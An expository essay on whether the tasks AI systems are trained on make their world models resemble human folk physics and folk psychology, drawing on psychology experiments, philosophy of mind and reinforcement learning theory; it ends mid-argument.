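# How training tasks shape whether AI world models resemble human folk theories

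## Folk theories, world models and training tasks

People use folk theories to predict what objects and other people will do. Most people share these theories without being taught them, and each one roughly explains some part of the world. AI systems now make many of the same predictions after learning from video, text, games or scientific measurements. The tasks a system is trained on may affect whether it develops something like a folk theory or divides up its surroundings in a quite different way.

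Take a person running to catch a high ball. *Embodied Heuristics* contrasts two explanations of how fielders manage it. On one, the fielder unconsciously does something equivalent to solving the equations of the ball's flight, which would take estimates of launch angle, speed, mass and friction. On the other, the fielder follows a rule of thumb that ties running directly to what the eye sees. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, describe one such rule: adjust your speed so that the tangent of the ball's angle above the horizon rises at a constant rate. Their own proposal lies in between. A fielder who knows the size of the ball and the strength of gravity can work out, at the moment of launch, how long the ball will stay in the air:

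T = 2sγ̇ / (gθ)

Here s is the ball's diameter, g is gravitational acceleration, θ is the angle the ball spans in the field of view, and γ̇ is the rate at which it climbs. The formula contains neither the ball's mass nor any account of why things fall.

Unlike the fielder, a video model given footage of the same catch must predict whole frames from the earlier ones, including the grass and shirt sleeves. The ball fills only a tiny share of each frame. A network trained only on planetary positions has a task even less like the fielder's. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on the coordinates of simulated planets and their suns at regular intervals. Those data contain no friction, ground or people. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits from their geometry alone, while Isaac Newton's laws explain the orbits and also apply to a thrown ball.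 A network that predicts planetary positions well might work in Kepler's way, in Newton's, or in neither.

All three predictors can be accurate while tracking different things. An abstraction groups situations that a system treats as the same because their differences do not matter to its tasks. The fielder can treat a white ball and a yellow ball as the same, but the video model cannot, because it has to get the colour right.

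### The basic terms

Most of the AI systems discussed here are neural networks, which are large sets of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, linked by connections of adjustable strength. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output and slightly adjusts each connection's strength to reduce that error.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a network learns from a large, general body of data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, which adapts the network to a narrower purpose. It teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

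An internal representation is the pattern of activity that an input causes inside a network as the network computes an output. In practice, it is a long list of numbers. Inputs that the network handles similarly tend to produce similar lists. Researchers often examine these lists with a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity, such as the speed of a ball, from another model's internal activity.

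A world model is what a system has learned about the states of its surroundings and how they change, as shown in its predictions or internal activity. For example, people know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball because they have a general grasp of how objects move and respond to forces (Yildirim and Paul, 2023, *From task structures to world models*).

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "world model". In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used the term for the part of a game-playing agent that learns a compressed account of the game's scenes and how they unfold. This part is a large network, and a much smaller network relies on it to choose actions. The term has since spread to video generators, language models and simulators for medicine and climate science, according to a survey with the same main title, *World Models* (2026).

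In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a stricter definition, which requires that a simple function can read a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a real living room and the world model is the robot's position on a floor plan, which is enough to decide where to steer. Accurate prediction alone is not enough, because a program could predict every board in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game.

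Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a more forgiving scheme from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, which ranks models by the questions they can help answer. A look-up table covers only the questions already stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but predicting where the planets will be tomorrow requires at least an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets. A full simulator can also show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. The broad definition of a world model includes everything above the look-up table. It also suits a comparison with people, since psychologists can ask people for predictions much more easily than they can identify an internal model in their neurons.

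A task distribution is the mix of inputs in a system's training, the outputs it has to produce, and how often each occurs. A toddler often tries to grasp, stack and pour things, but is never asked for facts such as the mass of Jupiter. Frequency matters as much as the inputs and outputs. Yildirim and Paul suggest that detailed knowledge of the world takes a lot of computation to use, so a language model will have about as much of it as its frequent training tasks justify. For example, a rough simulation is enough to tell whether a spilled liquid will run left or right, but tracing its exact path takes a finer one.

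One folk theory in biology is that plants are not really living things. People who learn the scientific account often keep the folk one as well, according to *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments*.

Folk physics, which psychologists also call intuitive physics, is the folk theory of how objects move, collide, fall and persist. Anyone who slides a mug along a table expects it to slow down and stop, as if the push had worn off. In *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, Vicovaro (2023) treats this expectation as a reasonable rule of thumb in a world full of friction, even though it contradicts Newton's law that a body keeps its speed when no force acts on it.

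Folk psychology is the folk theory that explains behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. When someone opens the fridge, looks inside and sighs, a flatmate concludes that they wanted milk and thought there was some left. Philosophers dispute whether this skill involves a theory. *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) describes the main rival view, that people understand each other by simulation, which has no body of principles at its core. The dispute matters little for a comparison with machines, because a folk theory can be a set of principles, a habit of simulation or a loose collection of rules of thumb, provided that it yields predictions most people share.

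*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) calls folk physics and folk psychology developmental "start-up software", which is present in infancy and can speed up later learning. The paper leaves open whether infants learn this software or are born with it. This matters when comparing people with AI, because a person's "training" may include evolution as well as childhood.

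### Two hypotheses

What might be called the human-task hypothesis says that systems trained on tasks like people's own arrive at approximations of folk theories. The non-human-task hypothesis says that systems trained on scientific data, or on other tasks that people do not perform in ordinary life, form abstractions that differ from the folk ones. Examples of non-human tasks include predicting the structure of proteins and learning a game purely by playing against copies of oneself.

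The human-task hypothesis and the non-human-task hypothesis can each be true without the other. Suppose that every capable predictor, whatever its training, comes to divide the world into solid, lasting objects. Models trained on home video and models trained on telescope data would then both resemble folk physics, so the human-task hypothesis would be right and the non-human-task hypothesis wrong. Now suppose instead that the video model relies on textures and blur and does not keep track of a toy that has rolled behind the sofa, while a protein model sorts molecules by features unknown to laypeople. Then the human-task hypothesis would be wrong and the non-human-task hypothesis right.

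The human-task hypothesis also requires more than good prediction. Folk theories are partly false, so a model that predicts physical events perfectly resembles people only where people are right. The most informative cases are those where folk theory and physics disagree. The non-human-task hypothesis does not require scientific training to produce scientific theories. The planetary network could lack both the idea that a push wears off and Newton's law of gravitation.

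### Four senses of "human-like task"

"Tasks like people's own" can mean at least four things. The evidence on each comes from different kinds of system and can be doubted for different reasons.

One sense is human-view data, meaning recordings of what people see and do, such as video from a camera on a child's head. The evidence here comes from video models, which are useful because people rarely state a theory of motion in ordinary footage, so a model that uses one has probably built it from the recorded events. But the model shares only the child's view. A child who wants a cup reaches for it and finds out that it is heavy, while the model only has to predict what comes next in the recording.

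Human-produced data are things that people write, say or choose, such as text and game records, and language models are the main systems that learn from them. These data already contain folk theories, in sentences such as "she thought he had left" and "it rolled to a stop", as well as physics textbooks that contradict some of those theories. A language model that reasons like a layperson may therefore have learned people's descriptions of a folk theory without rediscovering the theory itself. Yildirim and Paul suggest that a model could also answer the question about the ball and the box by comparing how plausible the two phrases are as text, without representing forces at all.

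A task can also be human-like because of its goal. An agent that has to help someone cook or carry a sofa through a door shares that person's goal, even if its sensors and limbs are nothing like a person's. The evidence on this kind of similarity comes from agents that work with people. It bears most directly on folk psychology, because a useful agent has to anticipate what its partner will do next. Attributing beliefs and desires to the partner is one efficient way to do this, but in a narrow enough task, a table of the partner's habits might be enough.

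Finally, researchers can train a model to reproduce the answers people gave in experiments, including their mistakes. The model is then almost certain to resemble people on the kind of question used in training, so the meaningful test is whether it also resembles them on new kinds of question.

These senses overlap. Answers in experiments are also human-produced data, but the last case is distinct because it uses them as the standard of success. A chatbot pretrained on text and fine-tuned on people's preferences fits several of these senses, so we can't tell from a human-like answer which of them was responsible.

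### Two rival explanations

A model's training tasks are only one possible reason it might come to resemble people. Its learning method may be another, which includes both its architecture (how the network's units connect) and its training objective (the error that training reduces). Any finite set of examples fits many possible answers, and each learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some of those answers over others. Vafa and colleagues trace the need for such a bias to the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over every rule that could have produced the data, so an algorithm that does well on some problems must favour the rules that fit them. An inductive bias that happened to match people's would yield human-like abstractions even from data very unlike people's own. *Convergence Without Understanding*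 (2026) attributes part of the similarity between language models to their common architecture, the transformer.

The other rival is the structure of the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They support this with an idealised argument. Imagine the world as a series of distinct events, and suppose that each way of observing it, by camera or in words, gives every event its own record. A certain family of learners arranges the records so that the similarity between any two, a and b, reflects how much more often they occur close together than chance would produce:

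similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ], up to a constant

If pictures and captions record the same events one-to-one, these frequencies stay the same, so a learner with only pictures and a learner with only captions end up with the same similarities. Real observation loses information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Touch conveys shape but not colour, and it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech." Two learners with different evidence can agree only as far as their evidence overlaps.

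The three explanations predict different patterns of results:

| What mainly decides the abstractions | Same method, different tasks | Same tasks, different method | Where the folk theory is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Abstractions differ | Abstractions agree | Human-like tasks tend to reproduce the human error |
| Learning method | Abstractions agree | Abstractions differ | The error appears only if the method's bias matches people's |
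| Structure of the world | Abstractions agree, more so in more capable models | Abstractions agree, more so in more capable models | The error fades as models improve |

In the table, a system's task distribution includes which part of the world its data covers. Friction, for example, is part of the world, but it is everywhere in household video and absent from planetary data. "The structure of the world" means whatever would push models the same way regardless of which part their data covers.

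Even so, the world-structure explanation overlaps with the task explanation. Huh and colleagues argue that representations converge partly because fewer of them can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so each added task narrows the options. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) goes further and treats task diversity as the key factor. A narrow system should therefore be under much less pressure to converge. Huh and colleagues accept this, and give protein prediction and lane-following as examples of tasks that may have little in common. Their view of narrow systems is very close to the non-human-task hypothesis. They also note that AI developers often set out to imitate human reasoning, so models might become more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. That possibility makes it harder to treat convergence as a fact about reality.

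Researchers disagree about how much models' representations converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" alternative that limits the claim of convergence to local neighbourhoods, roughly which items a model places closest to each other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) traces the disagreement to different criteria of similarity and leaves open whether representations converge on a larger scale.

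The explanations are also compatible with one another. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) presents a theory in which a network recovers the hidden variables behind its data only when several tasks, a bias towards simple solutions and a suitable architecture are combined. Separating the three in existing AI systems is hard because engineers choose the architecture and objective to suit the data, so the method and the tasks usually change together. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty in its own comparisons. The cleanest evidence comes from training one network design on two sets of tasks, or two designs on the same set.

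## Why human intuitions about objects and minds take the form they do

Psychologists cannot raise the same person twice on different tasks, so they look for mistakes that many people share and then change the task to see whether people still make them. Much of what they know about folk physics comes from such studies.

### Balls that curve and balls that drop

Much of folk physics is correct. Almost everyone expects a cup to stay where they left it and an unsupported plate to fall. People make more mistakes about objects that are already moving.

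The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* describes the best-known experiment, which the psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green published in 1980. They showed 47 students diagrams of balls on curved paths and asked how each ball would move once nothing forced it to curve. The right answer in each case is a straight line. For a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 33 per cent of the students drew a path that kept curving, and for a spiral tube 51 per cent did. Thirty per cent made the same mistake about a ball whirled on a string. Only 15 of the 47 students had never taken a physics course.

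In interviews, some participants said that the tube gave the ball a curving "momentum", which would eventually run out. McCloskey inferred that people hold something like the impetus theory of medieval scholars. On that theory, a push gives an object impetus, which keeps it moving, and the object slows down as the impetus drains away. In Newton's physics, only a change of speed or direction needs a cause.

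People make a related error about objects dropped from a moving carrier. Vicovaro describes a paper-and-pencil task in which about half the participants predicted that a ball dropped this way would fall straight down. In fact, it keeps its forward speed and lands further on. When the experimenters then asked people to drop a ball onto a target on the floor while walking, about half let go directly above the target and missed. In another study, about half the viewers reported a vertical fall even while watching a film of a curved one.

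The film result suggests where this "straight-down belief" comes from. The ball does fall straight down relative to its carrier, just as keys you drop while walking keep pace with you until they hit the ground. The belief is wrong only about the ball's motion relative to the floor. McAfee and Proffitt (1991), in *Understanding the surface orientation of liquids*, found a similar error. About 40 per cent of adults behave as if they do not know that water stays level in a tilted glass, and the paper showed that these people were working out the water's angle to the glass instead of to the surroundings.

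These intuitions about motion probably do not amount to a theory. In five experiments on thrown balls, Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that up to half of their participants believed a ball goes on accelerating after it leaves the hand. A belief in impetus cannot explain this, because according to Hubbard (2022), people who hold that belief think impetus starts to dissipate as soon as an object receives it, so the ball should slow down at once. People also answer physically identical questions differently. Vicovaro reports that they do better on the curved-tube problem when the tube is a garden hose and the ball is water. *Are Conceptions Of Motion Based On A Naive Theory Or On Prototypes?* reports that people interviewed while solving motion problems described acting out the scene in their heads rather than deducing an answer from principles. Hubbard sets out an alternative, that impetus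 is a rule of thumb people use for some judgements and not for others.

### False, or true only locally

A rule of thumb can be false in general but correct in the conditions where its users live. Rovelli (2013), in *Aristotle's Physics*, argues that this is true of Aristotle's theory of motion. Aristotle held that heavy things fall faster than light ones, that a thing falls faster through a thin medium than a thick one, and that a thrown object stops moving by itself. Rovelli derives all three claims, which schoolbooks treat as blunders, from Newton's laws for objects moving through air or water.

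The derivation for falling bodies is short. A body speeds up until the drag of the fluid balances its weight. Drag grows with the fluid's density, ρ, and with the square of the speed, v, so at balance

W = Cρv², and therefore v = √(W / (Cρ))

Here W is the body's weight and C depends on its size and shape. The formula ignores buoyancy, which is usually small. A piece of metal sinking in water reaches this speed almost immediately. At that point a heavier body of the same size and shape does fall faster, and any body falls faster through air than through water. Aristotle seems to have thought that speed was proportional to W/ρ, without the square root. He would have predicted that a ball four times as heavy falls four times as fast, but it falls only twice as fast. The third claim works similarly. Drag cuts the speed of a thrown object roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time since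 the throw, and gravity brings it down before it has gone very far.

Rovelli compares the relation between Aristotle's physics and Newton's to the relation between Newton's and Einstein's. In both cases, the older theory is a good approximation within a certain domain. Aristotle's domain does not include heavy objects dropped a short distance. As John Philoponus pointed out in the sixth century, a lead ball twice as heavy as another ball does not reach the ground in half the time.

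None of this defends folk physics, and Rovelli insists that Aristotle's system, with its spherical Earth and four elements, is not intuitive at all. But we can also ask whether each folk belief is right in some everyday setting. The belief that a push wears off clearly is, although a sliding mug is stopped by friction with the table rather than by air drag. The belief that a ball dropped by a moving carrier falls straight down is right for anyone who cares only where it lands relative to the carrier. The belief that a ball keeps curving after it leaves a curved tube is wrong, because friction slows the ball but does not keep it turning. The belief that a ball thrown upward speeds up after it leaves the hand is also wrong, since gravity and air both slow it as it rises. So some folk physics is right locally and some is just wrong, and everyday experience of friction and drag cannot explain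 the beliefs that are just wrong.

### Noisy simulation and its critics

One possible explanation for people's errors about objects is that they have the physical laws roughly right and go wrong somewhere else. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposes that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in video games but cruder and probabilistic.

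Take a stack of blocks that looks a little unsteady. The viewer cannot tell exactly where each block sits. On this account, the viewer mentally tries out several slightly different arrangements that all fit the view, runs each one forward with approximate physics, and tallies the results:

judged chance of a fall ≈ runs in which the stack falls / all runs

Suppose the stack is just stable but falls in seven out of ten simulated runs. The viewer will say that it is likely to fall. The viewer's physics is right, but uncertainty about the blocks leads to the wrong answer. Battaglia and colleagues report that a single model of this kind fits people's answers in five different tasks and reproduces several known illusions.

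The rival view is that people rely on rules learned from experience. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* gives the example of someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall off a table and expects a half-supported plate to fall too, because the two scenes look alike. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, critics of the simulation account, point out that people have a poor grasp of how thrown and falling objects move, which an accurate physics engine should predict well. Rules also need far less information than simulation does. You can know that the soup in a sealed flask will still be there after a bumpy bus ride without knowing the flask's shape or how the soup sloshed about.

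The simulation account is also hard to test. Vicovaro describes how its supporters attribute people's mistakes to noisy perception or to shortcuts that save mental effort, so it is hard to think of a mistake that would count against the account unless someone measures the noise separately.

Supporters reply that many of the famous errors came from still diagrams, which are an odd way to test a physics engine. *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* (Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, 1985) gives this some support, since it found that adults were better at picking out the correct path of a ball leaving a curved tube when they saw the ball move. But still diagrams can't explain the errors of the walkers who missed the target on the floor.

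### One pendulum, three tasks

In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul kept the physics the same and changed only the task. The 32 students whose answers they analysed each did three tasks about where a ball will go when its pendulum cord is cut in mid-swing.

In the catching task, students watched the ball swing on a screen, saw where a knife would cut the cord, and slid a bucket to where they thought the ball would land. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed put and the students chose when to cut the cord. The screen hid the ball's fall in both tasks so that students could not learn much by watching. In the drawing task, they sketched the path the ball would take on four paper diagrams of a pendulum.

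Smith and colleagues compared the answers with a model that uses Newton's equations for a flying ball,

x(t) = x₀ + vₓt and y(t) = y₀ + v_y t − ½gt²

where x₀ and y₀ give the ball's position at the cut, vₓ and v_y its sideways and upward speeds, and g the strength of gravity. They added uncertainty about how far away the pendulum was, and noise in judging the path and timing the click. The table gives correlations, in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

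| Task | Answers: people and model | Errors: people and model | Errors: one person and the rest (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching | 0.988 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Releasing | 0.998 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Drawing | 0.946 | −0.41 | 0.29 |

The errors are more informative than the answers here, because any sensible guess will correlate with the true landing place. When catching and releasing, people made the kinds of errors that a noisy Newtonian model predicts. For example, they tended to put the bucket too near the middle of the screen when catching and to overshoot it when releasing. Their drawings had different errors, which varied a lot from person to person, and nobody drew the path that impetus theory predicts. Of the 24 students whose catching and releasing best fitted the Newtonian model, only five drew paths that matched it.

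A second experiment tested whether students had made errors because the paper diagrams did not move. In it, 67 new students drew the ball's path on a screen, about half of them after watching the pendulum swing. Watching it changed some of the drawings but did not make them more accurate. A ball released at the top of the swing has no speed, so it drops straight down. Twenty-four per cent of those who saw only a still picture drew this correctly, compared with 6 per cent of those who had watched the swing. Many in the second group thought the ball would keep some of its motion.

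Smith and colleagues suggest that people choose a method to suit the task. Placing a bucket requires precision, which makes a simulation worth the effort. Drawing a path seems to call only for the general direction, so a verbal rule such as "it's going right and gravity pulls it down" is enough. They also consider the simpler explanation that people have only one system and drawing is a noisier measure of it. They object that people describe motion incorrectly in words even when they have not drawn anything.

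The experiment is strong evidence that accuracy depends on the task, but weaker evidence for two separate systems. Each student made 240 attempts at catching and 240 at releasing, but only four drawings, which always came last. Newton's equations outperformed the non-Newtonian models, but Smith and colleagues had to build those models themselves because earlier researchers had described people's misconceptions mostly in words.

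People's actions are sometimes more accurate than their explanations of how objects move, but not always. In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, people were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball coming out of a curved tube. However, people who tried to drop a ball onto a target while walking missed it. In *Development of naive beliefs about moving objects*, children aged six, eight and twelve tried to hit a target by dropping a ball as they moved, and those who believed the ball would fall straight down let go later than those who did not. Practice may explain why people do better at catching. They often have to catch or dodge moving objects, and they find out immediately whether they judged correctly, but they rarely need to hit a spot on the floor while walking past it.

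### What schooling changes

If everyday tasks keep folk physics in place, a physics course should add a second way of thinking without removing the first, and this is roughly what happens. In *Unlearning Aristotelian Physics* (1982), schoolchildren steered a simulated object that obeyed Newton's laws. They expected it to go in the direction they had last pushed it, but each push only adds to the object's existing motion. A university student who had studied physics used many of the same strategies. *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* also finds, in answers to a standard mechanics test taken after a course, a cluster of wrong answers that all assume a force along the direction of motion when an object follows a curve.

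In *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions* (2012), Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested whether folk theories persist in people who know the correct science. They asked 150 college students to judge statements from ten fields, ranging from astronomy to genetics, as true or false as quickly as possible. Some statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", had the same truth value in folk theory and in science. Others, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", used the same ideas but were true in one and false in the other. The students were slower and less accurate on the second kind. Shtulman and Valcarcel conclude that educated people still have the folk theory and must suppress it each time. The delay shows some kind of conflict, but it cannot show whether a whole theory survives or just a few strong associations.

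### Beliefs, desires and efficient paths

Folk psychology deals with mental states, which nobody can see. When other people's beliefs are true, you can often predict what they will do by looking at the world, so psychologists study cases in which someone's belief is false. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983) told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The children were asked where Maxi would look for it. None of the three-year-olds consistently answered correctly, compared with 57 per cent of children aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

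Younger children may fail for reasons that have little to do with understanding beliefs, such as trouble not blurting out where the chocolate is. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) therefore used a nonverbal test. A woman saw a toy in one hiding place but did not see it move to another. Infants of 15 months looked longer when she reached for the new place than when she reached for the old one. Attempts to reproduce such findings have had mixed results, and psychologists still disagree about when children first grasp that a belief can be false.

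An expectation that people act efficiently appears early and more reliably. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed 11-month-olds animations of a simple shape that went round obstacles to reach an object. When the obstacles changed so that the detour was unnecessary, infants looked longer if the shape still took it, which suggests surprise. They also looked longer when the shape went to a new object than when it followed its usual one to a new place, though this effect was weaker. On other tasks, the infants showed no clear expectation that a goal belongs to one particular agent, or that an agent will settle for something else when its goal is out of reach.

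Adults can also work backwards from an action to the goal behind it. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), propose that people do this with a model of how a roughly rational agent plans. The model gives the probability of each action for each possible goal, and Bayes' rule turns this round:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

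Suppose a flatmate gets up and turns left in the hall. She would turn left nine times in ten if she wanted the kitchen and three times in ten if she wanted the garden. If the two goals were equally likely before she turned, the chance that she is heading for the kitchen is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. Baker and colleagues showed people a shape moving through a simple maze and asked them, at various points, which goal it was heading for. Models that infer goals in this way closely predicted their answers.

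Later work extended the method to beliefs. In one example, a student walks past a Korean food truck to see what is parked round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck, and comes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he was hoping for a third truck, the Mexican one, which was not on campus that day. He never saw that truck, so the conclusion depends on what he could have believed before he turned the corner.

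### Is folk psychology a false theory?

Real people are less rational than these planners. They act from habit, or forget what they came for. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), the philosopher Paul Churchland goes much further and argues that folk psychology is an empirical theory and probably a false one. He says it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or learning, and can't explain even how someone catches a fly ball on the run. He also argues that it has barely improved since the ancient Greeks and fits badly with what neuroscience finds in the brain. He expects science to abandon beliefs and desires, as it abandoned the substances that alchemists believed in.

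Daniel Dennett rejects this charge's assumption that beliefs are supposed to be inner parts that a scientist could look for and fail to find. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he describes a strategy for predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purposes, and expecting it to act accordingly. You could also predict its behaviour from physics, or from what someone designed it to do, as you do with an alarm clock. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent really has beliefs, whatever is going on inside it. Beliefs are then rather like centres of gravity, which nobody expects to find by cutting an object open. On this view, Churchland's list of failures mostly shows where folk psychology stops applying, as short drops do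 for Aristotle's physics. Critics answer that Dennett sets the standard for belief too low, because two systems with nothing in common inside could count as believing the same thing.

Another reply, which has no parallel in physics, is that people change how they behave to fit folk psychology. Victoria McGeer argues in *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007) that folk psychology works partly as a set of norms. Children learn to give reasons for what they do. An adult who announces an intention and then does something else has to explain himself, so he has a motive to act as announced. Folk psychology predicts well partly because it helps produce the behaviour it predicts. This explains some of its success among people who have grown up with it, but not why 11-month-olds, who are too young to give reasons for what they do, already expect a shape on a screen to take the short way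 round an obstacle.

### How much is innate

Some psychologists think evolution gave people their basic expectations about objects and agents. The core knowledge thesis, associated mainly with Elizabeth Spelke, holds that infants start life with a few principles about both, and that later learning builds on these principles without replacing them. Two of the principles about objects are continuity (an object's path has no gaps) and solidity (two objects cannot be in the same place at once). The main alternative is that infants learn such principles through their own actions, such as reaching for things and following them with their eyes.

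*Early knowledge of object motion* tests the two views by comparing continuity with inertia (the tendency of a moving object to carry on smoothly). Adults are sure of continuity but less sure of inertia, so if infants begin with the core of adult common sense, they should expect continuity first. If they learn from action, they should expect inertia first, because an infant who reaches for a moving toy has to aim at where the toy is going. Infants expected continuity first, by six months at the latest, and were only beginning to expect inertia at eight to ten months.

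By six months, a baby has spent many hours looking at things. Researchers can't ethically deprive babies of that experience, but they can limit what chicks see after hatching. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara (2011) raised newly hatched chicks with a single small object, which the chicks followed as they would a mother. After the object disappeared from view, the chicks had to choose between two screens, only one of which was the right height, width or slant to hide it. They consistently chose that screen, even if they had never been able to touch the object. So, at least in chickens, some knowledge of solid objects can develop with very little experience.

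The dispute over infants' knowledge of agents is more open. Stojnić and colleagues list three accounts: infants have a unified set of abstract concepts such as goal and efficiency, they already understand something of mental states, or they piece their knowledge together from their own experience of acting. The patchy results at 11 months are hard to reconcile with any account on which infants gain this knowledge as a unified whole.

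Tasks may have shaped even innate principles, since ancestors who could not keep track of prey behind a bush would have left fewer descendants. But the well-known errors about motion do not look inherited. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the curved-tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. The youngest children did as well as the students, while school-aged children were more likely than either group to wrongly draw a curved path.

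## What a set of tasks requires a model to represent

The students in the pendulum experiment predicted a ball's fall much better when they placed a bucket to catch it than when they drew its path, so people may use only as much physics as a task requires. For simple tasks, we can work out mathematically how much physics is needed.

Take any two states of the world, such as two ways a ball might leave a table. If every task has the same answer in both, a predictor loses nothing by treating them as one. Merging all such states gives the coarsest abstraction that is sufficient for the tasks. In symbols, states s and s′ belong to the same group when

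f(s) = f(s′) for every task f

### A ball rolling off a table

A ball leaves a table of height h at speed v. If we ignore the air, it falls for √(2h/g) seconds, where g is the strength of gravity (9.8 m/s²), and it keeps its sideways speed all the way down. Its distance from the table when it lands is therefore

v√(2h/g)

Suppose the only task is to predict where a ball lands. A ball that rolls off a 0.8-metre table at 1 metre per second lands 0.40 metres away, and so does a ball that rolls off a 0.2-metre step at 2 metres per second. The predictor doesn't need to distinguish these cases, or even to represent height and speed separately, because the distance depends only on v√h, the speed times the square root of the height.

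If the predictor also has to predict when the ball lands, it must distinguish the two balls, because one takes 0.40 seconds and the other 0.20. The time depends only on the height, and the speed can be worked out from the time and the distance, so the two questions together require both height and speed. Mass matters only if we also ask how hard the ball hits the floor, and colour doesn't matter for any of these questions.

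Adding a question can split a group of states but never merge two groups. Some questions don't split any group. For example, anyone who can say where the ball will land can already say whether it will hit the rug.

Real tasks also cover a limited range of cases and tolerate small errors. Suppose every table is between 0.7 and 0.9 metres high. A ball that rolls off one takes between 0.38 and 0.43 seconds to fall, so the rule that it lands 0.4 metres out for each metre per second of speed is off by at most about 7 per cent, even though it ignores height. But if the ball rolls off a 20-metre cliff at 1 metre per second, the rule predicts 0.4 metres and the ball lands 2.0 metres out. A narrow range of inputs thus favours a local rule, like the folk belief that a push wears off.

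Stricter marking does not necessarily cure this. If the predictor has to be right to within 1 per cent, it can no longer ignore height, but a straight line is enough:

distance ≈ v × [0.404 + 0.25(h − 0.8)]

This is accurate to about 0.3 per cent for ordinary tables, but for the cliff it predicts 5.2 metres, which is less accurate than the cruder rule's answer.

### The argument from tasks

The ball suggests a general argument for the human-task hypothesis:

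1. Tasks fix which distinctions pay.
2. Learners drop the distinctions that do not pay.
3. Human tasks reward the distinctions that people make.

If all three premises are true, a learner trained on human tasks will end up with roughly human abstractions. The first two premises are also enough to support the non-human-task hypothesis, assuming that non-human tasks reward different distinctions.

### Do tasks fix which distinctions pay?

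Many AI researchers take for granted that what a model represents depends on its tasks. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), different models may represent different parts of the world, at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, provides an exact version of this idea.

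Such an agent often plans by estimating the value of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on. It improves a rough estimate v by looking one step ahead:

new v(s) = average of [reward now + γ × v(next state)]

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average depends on the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and on its model of what happens next. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if they produce the same updates for every policy and every value estimate in a given set. A delivery robot's model could be quite wrong about how curtains move and still be value equivalent to the real environment, because curtains never affect the robot's reward.

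Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. MuZero plans with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and good moves but never has to predict what the board will look like. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that more conventional methods build a model without regard to its eventual use, so they may model irrelevant parts of the environment.

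Adding policies or value estimates to the set can only reduce the number of acceptable models. Grimm and colleagues calculate how fast this happens in an environment with S states and A actions, if the agent already knows the rewards. With m independent policies and k independent value estimates, the number of quantities the tasks leave open is at most

S(SA − mk)

For 10 states and 2 actions, two policies and four value estimates leave up to 120 quantities undetermined. With two policies and ten value estimates, none are left, and only the true model fits. The value estimates must be independent, because one that is a weighted sum of earlier ones rules out nothing. Similarly, you learn nothing more about a ball by asking for its landing distance in feet as well as metres.

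*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must know, given what it can do. It proves that if an agent can pursue many different goals in one environment, including goals with many steps, an observer can extract an approximate model of that environment from the agent's choices.

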